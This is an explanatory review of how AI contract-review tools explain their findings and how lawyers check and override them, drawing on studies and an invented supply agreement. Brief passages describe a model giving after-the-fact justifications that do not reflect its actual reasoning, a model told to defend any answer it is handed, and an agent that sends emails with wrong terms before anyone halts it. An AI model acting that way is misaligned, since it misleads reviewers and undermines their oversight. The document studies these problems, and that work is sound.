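Lawyers already have a form of explanation that makes room for clause 18. Prajescu and Confalonieri make the case for structured arguments, partly on the ground that legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that a new fact or rule can overturn them. They use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into six parts. Applied to the supply agreement, it might look like this:

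| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's liability has a cap of twelve months' fees |
| Qualifier | For most losses |
| Premises | The words of clause 12 |
| Warrant | A general limit applies unless another term displaces it |
| Backing | The governing law's rules on interpreting contracts |
| Rebuttal | Clause 18 removes the limit for lost data |

A reviewer can see an empty rebuttal row but could easily miss the lack of a rebuttal in a paragraph of prose. Structured arguments can also form a graph in which some arguments attack others. In the simplest version, an argument stands only if every argument attacking it is defeated. Clause 18 attacks the claim that there is a general cap, so the claim is defeated if nothing attacks clause 18. If the lawyer then finds a term giving clause 12 priority over the rest of the agreement, that term attacks clause 18 and the claim stands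 again. The reviewer can see which point decides the matter and dispute it.

The outcome of a dispute depends on both the graph and the rules for evaluating it. Prajescu and Confalonieri give an example in which a company refuses to pay a freelancer in full for faulty software. They let arguments support as well as attack each other, treat the evidence of serious bugs as strong, and conclude that the company may reduce the payment. With only the attacks and the simple rule above, both sides' main claims fail, because nobody answers the freelancer's point that the contract set no penalty for defects or the company's point about the bugs.

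A row for exceptions is useful only if the tool looks for them. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links paragraphs by explicit cross-references and by similarity of meaning. The model then examines each paragraph together with those linked to it, and the reviewer sees the conflicting passages side by side and can mark one as an exception. Clause 18 contains no reference to clause 12, so only the similarity link could connect them.

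The researchers planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. The tool found 15 of the 20, while the same model without the links found eight. In the two longest contracts, it found seven of ten with the links and two without them. The links also raised the number of false alarms from six to 13, which is acceptable if each takes a few minutes to dismiss. The test favours the links somewhat, because a model wrote the contradictions using paragraphs that the same linking method had grouped. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) takes a simpler approach, prompting the model to list a clause's explicit and implicit references to other clauses.

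The main objection to argument-based explanations is that a well-formed argument may not be the model's actual reason for its finding. A language model can reach its answer first and then fill in all six parts of a Toulmin argument, including "Rebuttal: none". The format makes the explanation easier to challenge but does not make it faithful to how the model reached the finding. The explanation would be faithful if software calculated the finding from the arguments, so that adding or removing clause 18 necessarily changed the result. Even then, a language model would have to read the contract and identify the arguments, and that step would remain hidden.

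How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. A lawyer advising a client needs to justify the finding from the contract. The text, the exceptions and the rule connecting them are enough for that, even if the model reached the finding another way, just as a judgment can stand on its stated reasons whatever first persuaded the judge. A vendor trying to stop the tool from missing clause 18 again needs to find out why the model missed it, and a persuasive legal argument could distract from that.

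The best evidence for diagnosing an error often comes from the software around the model. Many tools search a long contract and pass only some passages to the model. If clause 18 is not among the logged passages, the search failed, and questioning the model will reveal nothing more. If the model did receive clause 18, rerunning it without the clause, and separately without the partner's note in the prompt, can show whether each affected the finding.

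### Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

Another response is to avoid opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use models they can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards can't match an opaque model completely, because if it did, people could use it in place of the model. She also rejected the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

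An Italian project on commercial leases gives Rudin's argument some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts*, Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict how far judges would reduce a tenant's rent because of the pandemic. They used 557 invented cases with features such as lost income and monthly rent. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was off by 10.9 percentage points on average and a neural network by 11.2. A simple linear model performed about as well. The team chose the forest and added SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, because they expected later versions to handle cases too complex for a linear model. By her argument, they gave up a transparent model for no gain in accuracy. The cases were few and artificial, though, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

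The balance is different for contracts because they are text. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues note that large language models outperform linear models and short decision trees on language tasks. Model quality mattered in their own tests on non-disclosure agreements, where their model reached an average F1 of 84% on statements that an agreement confirmed or contradicted, compared with 60% for an older language model. Both models are opaque, so this comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one, but a simple word-counting model would presumably do worse than either. Clause 18 matters because of how its meaning interacts with clause 12, and a short list of keywords would often miss that interaction.

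Rudin's case is therefore strong for the second half of the work. Once the cap, its exceptions and the value of the contract are known, the decision can follow playbook rules that anyone can read, so there is little reason to have a language model make it. Reading the clauses still needs the more accurate, opaque model. This division also helps a reviewer find hidden errors, which must be in the extracted terms.

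### The minimum a contract finding should carry

For ordinary review, a finding should carry enough for a lawyer to justify or reject it from the contract. The supply agreement might produce the following entry, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and scope | Cap of twelve months' fees; no cap for loss of customer data |
| Supporting text | Clause 12, in full, with a link; exact match to the signed copy |
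| Exceptions | Clause 18, in full, with a link |
| Where the tool looked | References to clause 12, other wording on liability, order of precedence, schedules, both amendments |
| What it could not check | The data-processing agreement, which nobody uploaded |
| Defined terms | "Fees" excludes expenses (clause 1.1) |
| Playbook rule | Rule 9, version 5: refer uncapped data liability to a lawyer |
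| Tested reliability | Missed 6 of 60 exceptions to liability caps |

The third row should read "none found" if the tool searched for an exception and found none, and "not searched" if it did not search. The reliability row should give a measured rate for this kind of finding. It should include a confidence percentage only if the vendor has calibrated it on similar contracts. The model can add a prose summary to the entry, but the summary should not replace any row.

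The vendor should also keep a record for diagnosis, which the reviewer doesn't need to see by default. It should contain the model version, the full prompt, the passages the model received and the extracted terms that went into the playbook rule. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the search missed clause 18 or the model misread it.

This specification would add little to a finding about governing law, so a tool could shorten that entry. For liability, indemnities and termination, the exceptions row is the one to test before buying. A firm can take ten signed agreements with a plain liability cap, insert clause 18 in a different place in each, and count how many findings change.

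## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can make the same decision even when a finding lists its exceptions and its tested miss rate. An explanation helps if it leads lawyers to reject more wrong findings without rejecting more right ones. One experiment has measured this on real non-disclosure agreements, using people in legal jobs and a model that is now old. Most other evidence comes from law students, lay participants or other kinds of document.

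### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Its two measures are the share of correct findings that reviewers keep and the share of wrong findings they correct. Both are needed because a reviewer who approves everything keeps every correct finding but corrects none of the wrong ones.

Overall accuracy combines the two rates, and it can mislead. If the tool is right a share *a* of the time, and reviewers keep a share *k* of its correct findings and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, accuracy after review is

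*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a tool makes 100 findings and 90 are right. One reviewer approves them all and scores 90%. Another keeps 80 of the 90 correct findings and fixes eight of the ten errors, scoring 88%. The second reviewer scores lower but has removed eight errors that the first left in. Rejecting a correct finding usually takes a few minutes of rereading, whereas missing an exception to a liability cap can do the client much more harm.

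People may also agree with a wrong finding without deferring to the tool, because they misread the contract in the same way. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a stricter measure, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Participants answer alone before they see the model's answer. Researchers then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the model is wrong.

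### What trust and satisfaction leave out

Planting errors for reviewers to find is a better test of an explanation than asking whether they liked it, though it takes much more work. A persuasive explanation can raise trust in a wrong finding as much as a sound explanation raises trust in a correct one.

Greater trust in an AI tool also doesn't always come with greater agreement with its recommendations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 software developers judge real code changes using AI reviews with three levels of detail. Some reviews gave only a recommendation to accept or reject, some added written comments, and the fullest also marked and explained the relevant lines of code. Trust was highest with the fullest version, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreement with the recommendation was highest with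 the middle version, at 89%. Agreement doesn't measure correctness either, since agreeing with a wrong recommendation is a mistake.

The same gap limits a survey by Parton and colleagues, whose model predicts rent reductions for Italian commercial leases. They surveyed 138 people with legal backgrounds, about two-thirds of them judges, legal scholars or lawyers. Participants read one invented case with the model's proposed reduction and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They then saw the three facts that had most influenced the prediction and rated their confidence again. Judges became markedly more confident, while some other groups hardly changed. Participants also saw three counterfactuals, each changing one of those facts, and rated the usefulness of such examples 3.72 on average, with judges averaging 4.25 and law students 3.50.

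The survey measured how confident participants were but did not test whether they could tell a good prediction from a bad one, so we don't know whether the judges' extra confidence was justified. The model's predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average, so in some cases that confidence would have been misplaced.

### Legal staff checking non-disclosure agreements

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues did measure correctness. They recruited people online who had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal functions and had passed a reading test. Each participant checked up to six statements against non-disclosure agreements, deciding whether the agreement supported, contradicted or did not address each statement. One statement was that the recipient may copy some of the confidential information in some circumstances.

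Participants first had three minutes to answer a simple question about the agreement, as a check on their attention, and then seven minutes to judge the statement. To discourage participants from simply copying the model, the researchers delayed the button that revealed its answer and confidence score, and let nobody move on for the first 90 seconds.

The experiment had five conditions, with 35 to 40 people in each and 1,108 judgements in all. The first showed participants only the model's answer and confidence score. The second added a "don't know" option and asked participants to imagine being a paralegal with past mistakes on their record. The third also told them after each decision whether they had been right. The last two kept all of this and added an explanation, either highlighted words or the three training examples that had most influenced the model. Participants in these two conditions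 answered once, saw the explanation and answered again.

| Condition | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | F1 points behind the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| Plus role, record and "don't know" | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| Plus feedback | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| Plus feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
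| Plus feedback and training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

In every condition, people working with the model did worse than the model alone. When the model was wrong, they were right at most 28.1% of the time, and that highest rate came when they saw no explanation beyond a confidence score. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer as the model at least 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two wrong answers. Participants reported moderate to high confidence in their wrong decisions.

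The reviewers also lost a lot of accuracy by rejecting correct answers. On the full test set, the model was right 88.7% of the time. Reviewers who keep 87% of those correct answers lose about 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, slightly more than the 11.3 points they could gain by correcting every error.

Participants in the explanation conditions answered twice, which showed how the highlights affected their answers. (The counts seem to pool both conditions, since the training examples had highlights too.) In 46 cases the model was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, and the highlights led to a correct second answer in 11 of them. But in 15 of the 323 cases where both had been right, the participant switched to a wrong answer. Participants also switched to a wrong answer in three of the eight cases where they had been right and the model wrong, bringing the total number of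 correct answers lost to 18.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that explanations halve the number of errors people catch. Each condition had about 220 judgements and the model was wrong in roughly one case in eight, so the figures for wrong answers are based on only about 30 cases each. The 28.1% is consistent with nine cases out of 32, and the 14.8% with four out of 27. Also, people in the first three conditions chose to see the model's answer for only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six agreements, while the explanation step apparently showed it to everyone. Some of the difference may therefore come from seeing the answer rather than the explanation.

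The official answers weren't always reliable either. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of the model's supposed errors from a smaller follow-up study, and 11 of the official answers changed. The first study may therefore have counted some reviewers as wrong when they were right.

The clearest improvement came from feedback, which raised the share of correct answers kept from 77.3% to 84.2%. Such feedback is hard to reproduce in practice because lawyers don't learn within minutes whether a contract review was correct. A firm could provide some of it by mixing in agreements that senior lawyers have already reviewed.

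The model was a version of Flan-T5, released in 2022 and very small by current standards, and the researchers had to cut long agreements to fit it. These percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to contract tools built on 2026 models. The time problem may well persist, though. Participants took an average of 212 seconds per statement. Reviewers who read enough to form an independent view have already done most of the review before they see the explanation, and those who read less have little to check it against. A better model might even make reviewing harder, because errors would be rarer and people struggle to stay alert for rare events.

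### Full text, passages or written reasons

Most current tools explain their output in prose or by showing passages, but the study of non-disclosure agreements tested neither kind of explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared both with the full document. They recruited 162 members of the American public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The articles came from a general-interest website, so the study provides evidence about checking extracted data, not about lawyers or contracts.

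Each participant judged 15 answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible but incorrect ones and editing them to match the style of the correct ones. One group of 54 people could search the whole article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

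| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers kept (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Irons and colleagues show error detection only in a chart, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Participants could only accept or reject the AI's outputs, 70% of which were correct. If *k* is the share of correct outputs they accepted and *c* is the share of incorrect outputs they rejected, accuracy is 0.7*k* + 0.3*c* and the acceptance rate is 0.7*k* + 0.3(1 − *c*). For the group with written explanations, the acceptance rate was 0.057 higher than accuracy, so 0.3(1 − 2*c*) = 0.057 and *c*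 is about 41%. This group missed about 59% of the errors, while the group with passages missed about a fifth.

The usual measures would not have revealed this. Neither overall accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the passages or the article. But the explanations did increase trust in the AI whose answers they were supposed to help check.

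The result is even easier to miss with a more accurate tool. Suppose these rates held for 100 contract findings, ten of them wrong. Reviewers would judge 92 findings correctly with written explanations, 89 with the full document and 84 with the passages. But they would miss six of the ten errors with explanations, between two and three with the full document and two with the passages. Compared with reading the full document, the explanations would save about 34 minutes and let through about three more errors. Whether the time saved justifies the extra errors depends on what the findings are about.

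The test's design put written explanations at a disadvantage in one respect. The model that wrote them was instructed to justify the answer it received, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so they were treating a one-sided argument as an independent review. A contract tool that produces a finding and then has a model explain it has much the same flaw. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give arguments for and against an answer, which have reduced overreliance in other work but not eliminated it.

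The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. For answers that combined several points, such as the recommended actions, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with written explanations. This analysis was exploratory, but it matches the problem with the invented supply agreement. The governing law there is a short answer in one place, while the liability position depends on both clause 12, which caps the supplier's liability, and clause 18, which removes the cap for lost data.

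People who saw passages accepted fewer answers than they should have, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer and they rejected what they could not confirm. They could not open the full article. A contract tool can link to the whole agreement, which might help reviewers accept more of the correct answers, though this experiment did not test passages together with access to the full document.

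### Tasks where explanations have helped

Written explanations helped much more in another experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from 27.5% of its errors. Model-written explanations raised these rates to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Expert-written explanations helped less, with rates of 68.3% and 36.2%. Accuracy was 47.0% when participants saw the AI's predicted probabilities, no better than with the answer alone.

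These figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 40% of the questions, yet participants missed more than half of its errors despite having good reason to stay alert. The most likely reason the results differ from those for the science articles is that an admission-test question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against a short text. A reviewer can't tell from an explanation of the liability cap whether it has left out clause 18.

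Court files are closer to contracts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for cases where the defendant never responded and a court must decide whether the claimant has met the legal requirements for judgment. The tool checks the file against a list of those requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations and tables from the filings. In an experiment with 66 law students, those using the tool were 25.9% faster per requirement than those working unaided. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reported a 5.6% gain in accuracy. The later version reports the largest gains on requirements that involved searching many documents, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

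Checking a contract against a playbook is a similar job, with a fixed list of questions and a fixed set of documents. Students did better with the tool's recommendations and quotations than without the tool, but the headline figures do not separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. They also do not show how often students caught the tool's mistakes.

Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) summarises a trial that also involved law students. According to the magazine, AI helps most on specific, well-defined tasks where lawyers can assess its output independently, and can be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning. Practising lawyers may do better or worse than students, since they are more likely to know where to look for exceptions in a contract but have less time to do so.

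### Putting the missing clause in view

Two recent designs are meant to show reviewers what a finding may have left out. The first, the tool from Sante and colleagues, links related paragraphs and displays possible contradictions side by side. Three contract lawyers from a large Brazilian firm tried it in sessions of about 30 minutes. They examined a planted conflict over late fees and penalties for bounced cheques, then explored contracts of 15 to 55 pages, thinking aloud as they judged each possible contradiction.

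All three found the evidence easy to interpret and said the explanations helped them validate the results. They particularly valued seeing the conflicting passages together. One pointed out that the tool sometimes labelled a rule and its exception as a contradiction. For clauses 12 and 18, that mistake would be useful because it would still bring the two clauses together. One said they would use the tool in their own work, one was neutral and one preferred the product the firm already had.

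Sante and colleagues suggest that comparing evidence does more to make such a review trustworthy than the model's accuracy does, but three lawyers' opinions can't establish that. The study had no group working without the side-by-side view and did not report how many errors each lawyer caught, so the design is promising but still needs testing.

The second design comes from litigation. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describe a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony given before trial. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, each with a page and line reference. The software then marks each fact as present in, partly present in or missing from the summary, and checks whether each citation supports its sentence. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited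 lines contain the amount but no reference to life insurance.

The list of missing facts shows what a finding left out, which a quotation cannot do. For the supply agreement, an equivalent list would contain every provision on liability and mark clause 18 as unused in the finding. But a model also compiles the list, so nothing would alert the reviewer to a provision missing from both the list and the finding. The paper demonstrates the software without testing it on users. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts caught more errors.

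### Whether explainability is only a formality

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that generative models sometimes invent facts or authorities because they produce likely words, and that nobody can properly justify a decision that rests on an invented fact. The models' fluent, confident style also discourages professionals from checking. In one example, a Turkish enforcement office preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. If the output may be false and the person responsible doesn't scrutinise it, European guarantees of explanation and human oversight become "largely formal". Gultekin-Várkonyi therefore recommends that lawyers avoid these tools until both problems are completely solved, which the article considers impossible.

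Invention is less of a concern in contract review than in legal research, because software can check quotations against the signed text. Confident wrong conclusions are a more serious problem. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three general-purpose systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI often applied rules from before a change in the law, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. The almost fivefold difference between Meta AI and ChatGPT suggests that buyers can reduce the problem by choosing and testing systems carefully.

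The evidence on overreliance is mixed. The people who accepted 86.5% of answers after reading written explanations behaved much as Gultekin-Várkonyi fears. The legal staff checking non-disclosure agreements often chose not to look at the model's answer, and they got wrong between 13% and 24% of the cases that the model got right. But they also tended to make the same errors as the model. A reviewer can rely on a tool too little for easy points and too much for hard ones, and a general warning against overreliance would not fix both problems.

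Some explanations do help reviewers catch errors. Lay readers given three relevant passages caught about 81% of the errors, roughly twice the rate of those given written explanations. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Gultekin-Várkonyi, helps explain this. According to the study, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough or when people have enough reason to check. A passage makes checking easier by supplying the evidence. A written justification mostly gives readers a reason to agree, unless they can verify each step on the spot, as with the admission-test questions.

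The argument therefore applies most strongly to written reasons for findings that depend on several clauses. It is too broad as a case against contract tools in general, since the law students who reviewed court files unaided made more mistakes than those who used the tool.

### Support for different contract tasks

The best support depends on where the evidence for a finding sits and on whether the reviewer can see all of it.

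| Contract task | Support to show | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short fact in one place, such as governing law | The passage, with a link to the contract | Moderate: a controlled experiment, but with lay readers and science articles |
| Checking a long file against a fixed list | A recommendation with quotations for each item | Moderate: law students and court files |
| A finding that combines several clauses | The related clauses side by side, with the full contract open | Weak: an exploratory result and three lawyers' opinions |
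| A calculation or inference from terms already on screen | Written steps that the reviewer can check | Weak for contracts: admission-test questions |
| Looking for omissions | A list of relevant provisions, marked as used or unused | Very weak: a prototype without a user test |

The table omits word highlights and influential training examples because the only experiment on contracts found no reliable benefit from either. There is little evidence that confidence scores help with individual decisions, although a calibrated score might help a firm decide which findings to review first.

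For liability, indemnities and termination, a sensible design would show the clauses first and hide the model's written reasons until the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. The reviewer could then compare the reasons with that view. This adds time to every finding, so it makes sense only for terms where a missed exception would be expensive.

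## What makes human review and override effective

Showing reviewers the right clauses helps only if they can act on them. A person overrides a tool by rejecting, changing, reversing or stopping what it proposes or does. Whether overrides make contract work more accurate depends on when the person can step in and how many of their changes are mistakes.

### Where a person can step in

In the invented supply agreement, clause 12 caps the supplier's liability and clause 18 removes the cap for lost data. The supplier's lawyer runs a contract tool on the agreement, and it reports the cap without the exception and drafts an email accepting the customer's terms. The lawyer has several chances to correct this, but later corrections are harder.

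The easiest override is to reject or edit the finding itself, because nobody outside the company has seen it and the fix takes a minute. But the correction may not reach everything that depends on the finding. If the tool has already copied "capped" into a risk score and the email, the lawyer has to correct those too, unless the software updates them.

The lawyer can also block the draft before it goes out, but only if the software cannot send anything without approval. A reviewer who receives a copy at the same time as the customer sees it too late to stop it.

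Some tools work as agents, carrying out a series of steps without waiting for approval between them. Stopping an agent mid-task does not undo the steps it has completed. Suppose an agent is renewing 40 contracts and has emailed 12 customers when the lawyer notices that it is offering the wrong terms. Stopping it protects the other 28 deals but does not recall the 12 emails. The European AI Act's wording on stop buttons, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, refers to a halt "in a safe state". For a contract agent, a safe state would have to include a list of what it has sent and to whom. Requiring approval before each outgoing email would be safer than relying on someone to press stop in time.

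Changing a playbook rule is the only intervention that affects contracts nobody has opened yet. If the tool keeps approving these agreements because rule 7 covers only the size of the cap, adding a rule about exceptions fixes the problem for every later contract. If a reviewer only rejects the findings one by one, the next reviewer has to discover the problem again. A bad rule also affects every later contract, so a firm should test a new rule on old contracts first and keep the previous version.

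The last chance for human override is refusing to sign. By then the business team has usually agreed to the deal and the other side expects a signature. The person signing may have seen only a summary.

Sending and signing are hard to reverse because they involve another party. Once a customer has read an email about terms, it knows what the supplier was willing to accept, even if the supplier withdraws the email. If the email amounts to a complete offer or an acceptance, it may even create a contract. Once a contract is signed, its terms generally bind the supplier even if nobody there read them. Changing them requires the customer's consent, and the customer may want something in return. Courts can sometimes correct a document that fails to record what both parties agreed, but they are much less likely to help a party that overlooked a clause.

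### What an override needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they aren't exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise these conditions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. For contract work, the conditions translate into fairly concrete requirements, and it makes sense to require a record as well.

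| Requirement | In a contract tool | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can hold a draft without asking permission | Only the sales director can delay a deal |
| Time | The firm sets workloads by how long checking takes | A daily quota leaves two minutes per contract |
| Competence | The reviewer knows this type of contract and the tool's weak points | A trainee checks data-protection terms alone |
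| Source text | The full current version, with schedules and amendments | The reviewer sees only the tool's summary |
| Record | The original finding, the change, the reason, the person and the date | The edit overwrites the finding |

Reviewers' motivation is harder to show in a table. A lawyer who holds up a deal hears complaints the same afternoon, but may not hear about a bad clause they let through for three years, if ever.

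In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They found that the literature tends to refer to human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used what they knew of the system's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops recorded opinions rather than error rates, and they involved student tests rather than contracts, but a lawyer who has to approve 300 findings in a morning is under similar time pressure.

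### When review improves accuracy

Even a reviewer with everything in the table can make the results worse. As before, accuracy after review is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*, where *a* is the tool's accuracy and reviewers keep a share *k* of its correct findings and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones. Review therefore changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *a*(1 − *k*)

Human review improves accuracy only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce by changing correct findings.

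The experiment on non-disclosure agreements shows how demanding this is. The model was 88.7% accurate on the full test set, and reviewers who saw highlights kept 87.0% of its correct answers and corrected 14.8% of its wrong ones. Combining these rates gives 0.887 × 0.870 + 0.113 × 0.148, or 78.8%, about ten points below the model alone. This figure is only an illustration, because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of the three possible answers in the sample that reviewers saw. The full test set has a different mix, so reviewers might have kept and corrected different shares there.

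A more accurate tool leaves less room for mistaken overrides. For 1,000 findings, this table gives the number of correct findings that reviewers can spoil before review does more harm than good:

| Tool accuracy | Wrong findings | If reviewers fix 14.8% of errors | If they fix half | If they fix all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.7% | 113 | 17 | 57 | 113 |
| 98% | 20 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 99.5% | 5 | fewer than 1 | 2 or 3 | 5 |

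Suppose a tool is 98% accurate, so 980 of its 1,000 findings are correct. If reviewers fix half of the 20 errors, they must leave at least 970 of the correct findings unchanged to avoid lowering accuracy. That requires a *k*, the share of correct findings they keep, of about 99%. If they instead kept 87% of the correct findings and fixed 14.8% of the errors, accuracy would fall from 98% to 85.6%.

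This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which contracts rarely do. Suppose leaving an error in place costs *M* and spoiling a correct finding costs *R*. Ignoring the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if

(1 − *a*)*cM* > *a*(1 − *k*)*R*

At the illustrative rates, *M* has to be about seven times *R* for the 88.7% tool and 43 times *R* for the 98% tool. Ratios that high are quite plausible for liability terms, but much less plausible for invoice dates. An overlooked uncapped indemnity could cost millions, while an unnecessary question to a colleague takes ten minutes.

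A spoiled finding does little harm, however, only if somebody looks at it again. If the reviewer changes a correct "no cap" to "capped" and the software accepts the change, the reviewer introduces the kind of error that review was supposed to catch. A tool can keep *R* low by sending disputed findings on important terms to a second person instead of letting the first reviewer overwrite them.

Review time matters as well. At the experiment's average of 212 seconds per answer, checking 1,000 findings takes 59 hours. If the tool is 98% accurate, 20 of those findings are wrong, and reviewers who fix 14.8% of errors would correct about three of them, which works out to nearly 20 hours of review per correction.

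### Sending only some findings to a person

Deferral means sending only selected cases to a person for decision, ideally those the tool is likely to get wrong. The argument for it is that reviewers can't introduce errors into findings they don't see. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested deferral in a second study on non-disclosure agreements.

Researchers gave a second model, the deferral model, the agreement, the statement to check and the first model's answer, and had it decide whether an expert should take over. Two of the deferral models learned from about 1,400 of the first model's earlier answers, some right and some wrong. A third, GPT-4o, instead received instructions, either alone or with 30 worked examples. The test used 371 answers. Recall here is the share of the first model's errors that the deferral model picked out.

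| Deferral model | Recall |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained | 10% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 10% |
| GPT-4o, 30 examples | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained | 30% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of about 40 errors, of which the best model found 12 and missed 28. Giving the deferral models the highlighted words reduced recall from 10% to 5% for Llama 2 and from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o, a difference of one or two errors.

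The researchers also tested how people would handle the deferred cases. They gave 43 participants only model answers that had been marked wrong and warned them that the AI had most likely made a mistake. The participants' F1 over 73 judgements was just 34.2%, partly because some of the official answers were wrong. A researcher rechecked 29 official answers and corrected 11, which raised the participants' score on those cases from 34.9% to 79.4%. The corrected score is probably too high, because the researcher changed an official answer only when persuaded by the participant's reasoning. But the model's score on the same cases also rose, from zero to 27.3%, so some of the answers counted as errors had been correct.

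From these results, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated the effect of perfect deferral, in which people review only the cases the model gets wrong. The model was wrong on 237 of 2,091 test cases. At 212 seconds each, people would need 14 hours to review those cases, compared with 123 hours to review all of them. Performance would reach 92.6% if the 88.7% that the model got right stayed right and people scored 34.2% on the rest. This estimate is rough because it mixes accuracy with F1.

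Perfect deferral would catch all 237 errors, but a deferral model with 30% recall would miss 166 of them. On the same rough assumptions, overall performance would be about 90% at best, barely better than the model alone. The deferral models in this test are old, and current ones would presumably catch more of the same errors. But current contract tools also make fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder for another model to detect.

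Firms can also set rules for what a lawyer must review, such as every finding on liability, indemnities and termination, every poor scan and every point on which two models disagree. Such rules take account of how much harm an error would do, unlike a model trained only to predict errors. They still miss mistakes on terms that the firm classed as routine.

### Whether people improve the tool or the tool improves people

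A well-known randomised trial seems to give a much more favourable picture of people working with AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan each do six legal assignments, two with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), two with a legal research tool (Vincent AI) and two without AI. Only about 42 students therefore did each assignment in each condition.

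Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the overall quality of students' work on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six assignments faster. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported that students in an earlier trial with GPT-4 worked much faster, but that quality improved only slightly and inconsistently.

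Neither tool improved quality on the one contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was also mixed, and Vincent AI lowered it on one assignment, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The graders scored accuracy separately from qualities such as clarity and organisation. Overall quality was an average of these scores, so it could rise without the work becoming more correct.

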